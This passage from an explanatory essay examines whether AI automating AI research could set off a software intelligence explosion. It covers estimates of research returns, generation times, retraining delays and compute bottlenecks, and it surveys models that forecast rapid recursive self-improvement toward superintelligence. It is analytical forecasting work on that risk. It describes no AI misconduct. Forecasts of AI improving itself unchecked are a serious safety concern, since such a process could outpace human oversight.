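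The most cited estimates now come from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. It compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, used as a proxy for research effort. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals. The interval for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, starts just above the threshold, while the other two, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include it.

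Published papers are an odd measure of work at companies that keep many of their methods secret, so Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending. This gives an *r* of 0.96, just below the threshold.

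Later estimates are also close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates returns in efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Most of the central estimates of *r* are close to 1 or above it. This undermines a confident claim that diminishing returns will prevent an explosion, but none of this evidence establishes that *r* is above 1.

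### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues worked out what would follow if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right. They averaged the values for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

If each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times for the pace of progress to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine and set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The nine doublings would take about 17 months in total. After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

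The calculation starts after AI has taken over all AI research. It leaves out limits on compute and data, and it keeps *r* constant. It also assumes every improvement can be used immediately, although training a new model takes months. But it may understate early progress, because it assumes the first doubling happens at today's pace and ignores the jump in the workforce that full automation might bring.

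A less obvious problem is the estimate of 1.40 for λ. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by more than 2.6, so researchers would help each other far more than they duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. Their data give only an average growth rate for efficiency, which constrains the ratio of λ to β much better than it constrains either value. They hope the ratio is about right even if the separate values are not.

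But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference. Suppose the ratio stays at 1.39 and λ falls to 1, the largest value Jones's equation normally allows. Then β is 0.72, and the pace takes about 23 months to rise tenfold. With λ at 0.6, it takes about 37 months. So the same returns to research could produce a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half or in three years.

Even three years would be very fast. The figure of 1.5 years is best read as an illustration of how much could follow from an *r* moderately above 1, not as a forecast. The equation reaches infinity at about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold mark, so the fastest growth it predicts comes close to the point where it must fail.

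### Weak data

To estimate *r* well, researchers would need a long record of how good the software was each year and how much work went into it. Computer chess comes close, because programs have had ratings for decades. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, such detailed records are rare in software. Ho and Whitfill had to treat progress in language models as steady, although they suspect it sped up when companies began to train models to reason at length.

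The estimate of *r* depends heavily on the growth rate chosen. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The other figures they collected range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all the improvements in a modern system combined. If research effort tripled each year in every case, these figures would put *r* between 0.4 and 2.1.

Research effort is also hard to count, because fields and companies use ideas developed elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, and that idea owed a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only papers about language would leave out that work, and counting only OpenAI's staff would leave out the academics whose ideas the company used.

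It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the estimate of *r*. Epoch AI warns that a field that borrows progress from elsewhere will appear to have higher returns than it does. But Ho and Whitfill point out that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Counting both would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise *r*.

AI companies could settle some of this by publishing what they know. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the companies' research budgets goes to running AI systems that do research. The researchers also lacked reliable figures for the training compute of most models released since 2024. As AI does more of the research, estimates of research effort that leave out its contribution will become less useful.

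### People and chips grew together

Like the gains since GPT-2, all of these estimates come from years when the supply of compute was growing quickly. More chips allow more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may be due to the extra chips.

Ho and Whitfill illustrate how much this could matter with Cobb-Douglas, a common economic formula in which each 1% increase in an input raises output by a fixed percentage. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and stops growing, an increase in labour has only a third of its former effect, so every estimate of *r* falls to a third of its original value. The estimate for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and every other central estimate is below the threshold too.

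This is probably the most serious objection to treating the historical estimates as evidence for a software intelligence explosion. How much it matters depends on how well AI labour can replace experiments, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* could not settle. Forethought also notes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time.

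Some algorithms help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains when training compute is plentiful but small gains when it is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to take advantage of them. Past returns could look excellent in that case, but if the supply of compute stopped growing, capabilities would soon level off, no matter how many AI researchers were at work.

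They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they knew more chips were coming. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for methods that made better use of the chips they had. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute never stopped growing.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of the same records will not help much, and propose experiments. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves its software. It could also test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving the different budgets to AI agents instead of people, which would be cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make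 with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### Far outside the observed range

Jones designed his equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

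Taken literally, the equation gives absurd results at such speeds. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill imagine infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Even these copies could not finish the job in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can achieve. This version avoids the absurd results but is harder to fit to data.

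The value of *r* must also fall eventually, because there is some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* allows for efficiency to improve by a further 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation. That range is a judgement, and nobody has measured the limits. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculated needs fewer than three factors of ten. If Forethought is roughly right, limits on software would not prevent that speed-up, though returns could decline well before software reaches them.

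### More workers or better ones

Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* in the derivation means treating efficiency as the number of AI researchers that a given amount of compute can run, which is inference efficiency. The estimates of *r* for AI mostly use training efficiency, and improving that usually gives a developer a better model rather than more copies of the old one.

Using these estimates in the equation requires assuming that a model made with twice the effective training compute does twice as much research. Chan and colleagues make this assumption but call it potentially questionable. Nobody has shown that the returns are the same for both kinds of efficiency, either.

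A larger number of researchers may also not make up for lower ability. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Radford, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects as implausible. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change little about the world.

Accounting for intelligence could raise or lower *r*. A slightly better researcher may be worth many average ones, in which case gains in capability would strengthen the loop more than the equation implies. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, so measuring progress by intelligence would give a lower *r*.

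Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems that can make themselves cheaper could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful. This argument holds only if the systems can already do every part of the research. Otherwise, people still have to do the remaining parts, and improving the software doesn't increase the number of people.

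## How long each generation takes

A loop that makes small gains quickly can improve a system faster than one that makes large gains slowly. Suppose one loop doubles a system's performance every six months, while another improves it by 10% every week, compounding. After six months, the second loop has multiplied performance by about 12.

The *generation time* is the time from when an AI system starts work on its successor to when the successor starts work. Ord took the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and showed that generation time determines which kinds of explosive growth are possible.

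A better training method does little for research until developers have trained a model with it, and the old model is still used for the research in the meantime. Jones's equation has no such delay between generations. It treats improvement like interest that compounds continuously, so each small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next.

### Growth in steps

Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The howl grows in steps because sound takes time to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone. If they were 30 metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second. Steps that short seem smooth, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but steps in AI development can last months or years.

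Suppose that every generation takes three months, and that the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. Capability rises about a thousandfold in the first year and 69-billion-fold in two. It is still finite, because only eight generations fit into two years and each multiplies capability by a finite number. The same reasoning applies to any other date and any other finite gains, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time if the generation time is fixed or has a minimum above zero.

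Predicted growth can be very different depending on whether a model treats improvement as continuous or as a series of steps of fixed length. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability, capability in the continuous model reaches infinity at a finite date. With fixed steps, the same rule produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, but capability remains finite at every date.

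Both stepwise examples are super-exponential, because their percentage growth rate keeps rising, but neither is singular. In the equations economists normally use, all super-exponential growth is also singular. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case when the loop runs in steps.

In the three-month example, the generation time stays the same, while the doubling time falls from three months in the first generation to 11 days in the eighth and keeps shrinking towards zero. The doubling time is therefore not a substitute for the generation time here.

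### Ord's theorem

If generation times shrink, infinitely many generations might fit into a finite period. Ord proved that growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up without limit.

If generation *n* takes time T_n and adds ΔA_n to capability, capability grows without limit in a finite time only if the sum of all the T_n is finite and the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

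If the first condition fails, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, each with a finite gain, so capability is still finite on that date. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and approaching zero isn't enough to ensure that. Times that keep halving have a finite total, but if generations last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total grows without limit.

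Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose generation *n* takes 1/n years, and each one multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of the current capability. The growth is not singular, despite the enormous gains. Now suppose generation *n* takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. This growth is singular, although capability takes about a hundred years to reach infinity and progress is unremarkable for nearly all of that time. The theorem determines which growth is singular, but a government worried about the next few years would also need to know how long each generation actually takes.

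### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the last. He estimated that computing power per dollar doubled about every four years. He reasoned that the doubling time would fall to two years once machines were doing as much computer science as humans, and would shorten further as the artificial workforce grew.

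In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Suppose, however, that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to build and test anything new:

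| Doubling | Speed compared with the start | Year reached, no floor | Year reached, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2nd | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3rd | 8 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4th | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| 6th | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 9th | 512 | 3.99 | 5.00 |

The two columns are identical up to the fourth doubling, so an observer could not tell the versions apart during the first three and a half years. After the fourth doubling, the version with a floor grows exponentially, sixteenfold a year. Its speed reaches 512 times the starting level by year 5 but never becomes infinite.

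Solomonoff's equations reached infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on how quickly people spent money on AI computers. He took this as a sign that the equations would break down. He instead expected the scientific workforce, human and artificial together, to grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time even if speed doesn't double every generation. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) found that this happens if computing power grows as the square of accumulated knowledge. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential. Similarly, if the *n*th generation is n² times as fast as the first, so that the tenth is 100 times as fast, all the generations together take 1.64 times as long as the first. If the first takes two years, growth reaches infinity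 after 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, so that the tenth is ten times as fast, the total time increases without limit and growth never reaches infinity.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, studied continuous growth at a rate equal to the current level raised to some power. The level becomes infinite after 1 unit of time if the exponent is 2, after 10 units if it is 1.1, and after 100 units if it is 1.01. If the exponent is exactly 1, the level never becomes infinite. Real measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to distinguish exponents this close together.

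### How long the loops in AI development take

AI systems can improve their successors in several ways, and the durations differ enormously:

| What the AI improves | Rough time for one pass |
|---|---|
| The scaffold around an existing model | Seconds to days |
| An existing model, through further training | Weeks |
| A new model, trained from scratch | Three months or more for the training run alone |
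| Chips and the factories that make them | Years, or decades for a new way of printing chips |

The fastest loops are probably the weakest. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold many times a day, and some of the changes will help, but the underlying model stays the same. Ord thinks such an agent would soon run out of useful changes. To keep improving, it would need a better model, and the longer loops would then limit how fast it could progress.

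Training from scratch complicates a software intelligence explosion because it is powerful but slow. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues that ended with progress ten times as fast, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. At that rate, a model that took three months to train would be many doublings out of date before it started work.

### Can training runs get shorter?

Eth and Davidson argue in their Forethought report that better algorithms would shorten training as well as improve models. Suppose a training run takes two months and new methods then make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the next run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. Developers would have good reason to do this in a race where models go out of date within weeks.

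Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His central guess was that, ignoring retraining, software would have to double in quality about five times for the pace of progress to double. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which goes entirely into halving the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining would slow the fastest explosions most. In an extreme scenario where a single doubling was otherwise enough, it would raise the number to two.

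His spreadsheet model gave a much larger delay. It starts with AI research already fully automated and progress about ten times as fast as in 2025, but with training runs still taking 100 days. For one set of inputs, software reached infinity in 5 months if new methods could be used instantly and in 16 months if they required retraining. With retraining and a first run of 30 days, it took 10 months. The delay is larger than the 20% estimate because the model assumes that automation arrives suddenly. If it arrives gradually, developers will already have shortened their training runs by the time progress becomes very fast.

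Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months was unlikely unless training runs had already become shorter or developers could make large gains without retraining. Such gains might come from scaffolds or from methods that make trained models run faster, but his model leaves out both.

The argument also assumes that developers can divide the training work among enough chips to finish it sooner. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more. Each halving of training time uses up a doubling of efficiency, so cutting a run from 100 days to one would use up a hundredfold gain. For growth to reach a singularity, runs would have to keep shrinking towards zero. Ord expects run lengths to reach a minimum, and Eth and Davidson don't claim otherwise.

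### A threshold with a delay

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built the delay into a model of when the loop becomes self-amplifying. He borrowed an idea from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. His reproduction number for AI research is:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one later, and if *R* is below 1, the improvement's effect fades.

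In the basic model, extra money, staff or chips speed up progress but don't change *R*. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that the loop has passed the threshold, and a loop just above the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time.

The delay limits how quickly an improvement can amplify itself. However much research a company does, the extra gain can grow at most *R*-fold per pass. If *R* is 2 and the delay is six months, the gain can at most double every six months.

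Burtsev then ran scenarios on a scale from 0, today's capability, to 1, a fixed ceiling. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The delay was six months throughout, and only *a* varied:

| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
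| None | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The table shows how the parts interact, but its figures are not forecasts. Nobody has measured *a*, Burtsev chose the positions of the two milestones for illustration, and the 24 years come from expert surveys that put AGI at around 2050. Feedback well below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the last row, the move from AGI to superintelligence takes less time than a single pass of the loop, so a fixed delay rules out infinity but still allows a very abrupt jump.

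In every scenario with feedback, *R* eventually falls towards zero, because progress gets harder near the ceiling. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another burst.

### How an explosion would end

Ord considers a similar sequence plausible, with the generation time reaching its limit before capability does. While people do all the research, growth is exponential. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, as in the Solomonoff example with a floor. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens. Growth in the third stage is exponential only if each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. If each added a fixed amount instead, growth in that stage would be linear.

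On this view, rising growth rates are weak evidence of how far the process will go. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, growth would be super-exponential, but capability would never become infinite. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't show how far the process will go without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Evidence about how far and how fast generation times can fall would help, and he suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report these times.

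The height of the ceiling is even less certain. The highest possible ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Resources set a lower ceiling, since the solar system has one star and expansion beyond it would be slow. Progress might stop earlier, at the limits of silicon chips and neural networks already mentioned, or earlier still because of some weakness in the AI that began the process. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels, and it is risky to assume that either would produce something close to omniscient.

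Training data could be another limit. Developers now improve it partly by paying human experts, who will be less help once AI is better than they are. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion but not stop it. Reinforcement learning already produces some superhuman data, which supports the argument most strongly for work that a program can check.

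In a Forethought study of how quick and big an intelligence explosion would be, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They assumed that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning, and that developers would use about 10^28 to train the first AI able to automate all AI research. Matching human efficiency would then bring a 10,000-fold gain, which they widened to a range of 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

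Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could improve by a further four to ten factors of ten beyond human learning. People learn from little data compared with AI systems, and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their profession. Their brains also have to fit inside a skull and send signals slowly. Adding up the advantages AI could have over people gave as many as 14 factors of ten, which Davidson and Houlden cut to ten because some might overlap. Including the gains up to human learning, the total is the 6 to 16 factors of ten mentioned earlier. They put the recent pace of AI progress, from software and compute together, at one factor of ten a year, so the total equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

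### Simulating the speed and size

Davidson and Houlden used this range in simulations of a software intelligence explosion. The simulations begin when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses for safety checks. Four inputs vary at random:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
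| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect on the pace of doubling research labour, in doublings | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mainly on opinion. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of about tenfold. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28-fold. A simple economic formula gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of eightfold to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

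They adjusted the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 for *r* much as Eth and Davidson had, then lowered it further because returns would probably worsen over time. This gave a middle value of 1.2. In the simulations, *r* keeps falling and reaches zero at the limits of software.

They reported these probabilities:

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
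| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace of AI progress, which they attributed half to software and half to compute. Making three years of progress in one year through software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements. They thought making thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

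The results mostly reflect a guess about how much a sudden increase in research labour would help, and depend less on the feedback loop than they may appear to. Davidson and Houlden assumed an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely. That assumption alone gives a 60% chance of at least a sixfold speed-up, enough for three years of progress in one if the pace then stayed constant, and a 17% chance of at least a twentyfold speed-up, enough for ten. Both probabilities are close to the simulated results. With the middle value of every input, the feedback loop at first makes each software doubling only about 3% shorter than the one before, and progress starts to slow long before software reaches its limits.

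Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They tested a version with retraining, which changed the probabilities by no more than two percentage points. But that version assumes that the length of a training run halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, with no minimum. If runs stayed at three months, only four generations would fit into a year. To make ten years of progress in that year, each generation would have to bring two and a half years' worth, unless some of the progress came from better scaffolds and further training.

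## What could slow or stop the loop

Long training runs and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow the loop even if AI could do every part of AI research. AI can't currently do every part, and the parts it can do still depend on chips for experiments and data for training. A shortage of either could prevent an acceleration or cut one short.

### Work that still needs people

The tenfold limit described earlier applies while people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed. The limit rises as their share shrinks, to a hundredfold if AI does 99% of the work and a thousandfold if it does 99.9%.

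According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much those tasks will slow everything else. They note that GPT-6, a model from September 2026, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may also lack research taste, a feel for which ideas are worth trying. But in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which ideas will work.

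*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, models AI gradually taking over research. It splits AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Doing a task better with the same compute counts as efficiency.

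Suppose that a company has 1,000 human researchers, and that research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so extra work on one can't make up for too little on another. The model then gives these totals, with the AI workforce and the research done both measured in human researchers:

| Tasks AI can do | AI workforce | Research done |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 99,000 | 10,000 |
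| 99% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Making the AI workforce eleven times larger doesn't increase research output by itself, because the 1,000 people still do a tenth of the work and can keep up only until the total workforce reaches 10,000. Extending AI to 99% of tasks doesn't help by itself either, because the company still has only 10,000 workers, human and artificial, and must spread the same compute over more tasks. Making both changes multiplies research output by ten.

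Real tasks are probably not so rigidly linked. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions and rises as extra work on some tasks makes up for less on others. With unlimited AI labour, the most research a company could do is:

ceiling = number of people ÷ (human share of tasks)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))

With a human share of 10%, the familiar limit of ten times what the people could do alone applies only in the most pessimistic case, where the elasticity is 0. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

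For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both this ceiling and efficiency. Tadepalli calls these two numbers of doublings the capability returns and the efficiency returns, respectively, so both must be above 1. (The efficiency returns are the *r* of Jones's equation, applied to inference.) In his model, an explosion can happen even though the human share of the work never reaches zero, as long as that share shrinks fast enough.

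Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software. He calculated from the spread of lengths among 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

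He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

At the central estimates, doubling research raises the ceiling on capability about 11-fold but efficiency by a factor of 2.1. Low efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion in 37% of the simulations, while low capability gains alone did so in 7%. If efficiency returns were just 6% lower, the central case would not produce an explosion.

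The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an intelligence explosion, not the probability of one. The input ranges reflect how widely published estimates disagree. The rate of efficiency growth matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

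The capability estimate may be less certain than its interval suggests. It assumes that tasks are hard for AI only because they are long, and that METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI company. Deciding which project to fund might take a good researcher ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can program for a day. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

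### More researchers, the same chips for experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as gas and electricity are for heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like buses and drivers. If research labour and experimental compute are substitutes, a company with a huge AI workforce and a fixed stock of chips could choose its experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If they are complements, most of the AI researchers it added would be waiting for chips.

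Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu worked out what this means for the loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. In the notation of Jones's equation, their conditions for an explosion on fixed chips are:

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (substitutes) | λ is greater than β, so *r* is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's weight in research is greater than β |
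| Below 1 (complements) | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

They consider the condition for complements implausible, because a fixed team of people could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Even if labour and compute are complements, extra labour could still produce a burst of progress, and its size would depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between them. If the two start with equal weight, unlimited labour in Whitfill and Wu's formula could double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, multiply it by 16 at 0.8, and multiply it by 512 at 0.9. At 0, extra labour would add nothing.

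To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with each of the 27 observations covering one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and they measured how the companies changed their mix of computation and researchers.

The first version of the analysis measures research compute in raw calculations and finds an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and compute, which makes them strong substitutes. When the price of compute halves relative to pay, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

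The second version counts the experiments a company could run at close to the full size of its latest models, and it gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One version uses the price of a single calculation, which was falling. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as its price falls are usually using it to replace something else. The other version uses the price of a near-full-size experiment, which rose even relative to researchers' pay because models grew so quickly. By that measure, companies devoted more of their budgets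 to compute as it became more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

Better algorithms would not remove the bottleneck in the second version. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for a full training run by the same proportion, so a company still can't run more experiments relative to the size of its models. This weakens Forethought's argument that algorithmic progress would let a fixed stock of chips support more and more experiments.

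The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. They warn that the second estimate especially could be badly wrong, because they assumed that the number of possible near-full-size experiments stayed fixed over the whole decade. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they had to guess which chips some companies were using. The first estimate also changes with the data and method. It falls to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, when they calculate compute prices differently.

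Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The first uses better data. The argument for the second is that if the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed greatly.

How much a shortage of chips would slow the loop depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what will work at full size. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, but AI that kept getting better at such predictions might. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but warn that small experiments may reveal less and less as the largest models grow.

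### Gains that depended on scale

A shortage of chips could also limit how much a new algorithm helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past improvements were equally useful at every scale. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years and measured how much compute each one saved. Most made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested changes made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

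They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew as they raised the performance target, and at the harder of two targets the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute. Extrapolating to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the early transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data increased efficiency by a further factor of 3.7, and this benefit also grew with scale.

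Researchers accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or almost twelve doublings. About ten of those doublings (88%) came from the two changes that help more at larger scales. All other changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6. The researchers estimate that in very small training runs, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips under Moore's law.

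This makes past progress a doubtful guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. If nobody invented anything and companies just kept training larger models of the current design, algorithmic efficiency would still appear to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, although it wouldn't rise at all against an ordinary transformer. The apparent gain would arise because the current design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

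Tadepalli based his estimate of efficiency growth on four sources, one of which was the part of these gains that doesn't depend on scale. Using that source alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1 instead of 1.07, which would rule out an explosion.

That figure is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million adjustable settings and extrapolated far beyond that size. LSTMs might have done better at large scales if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although they cite an estimate that the gain from these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

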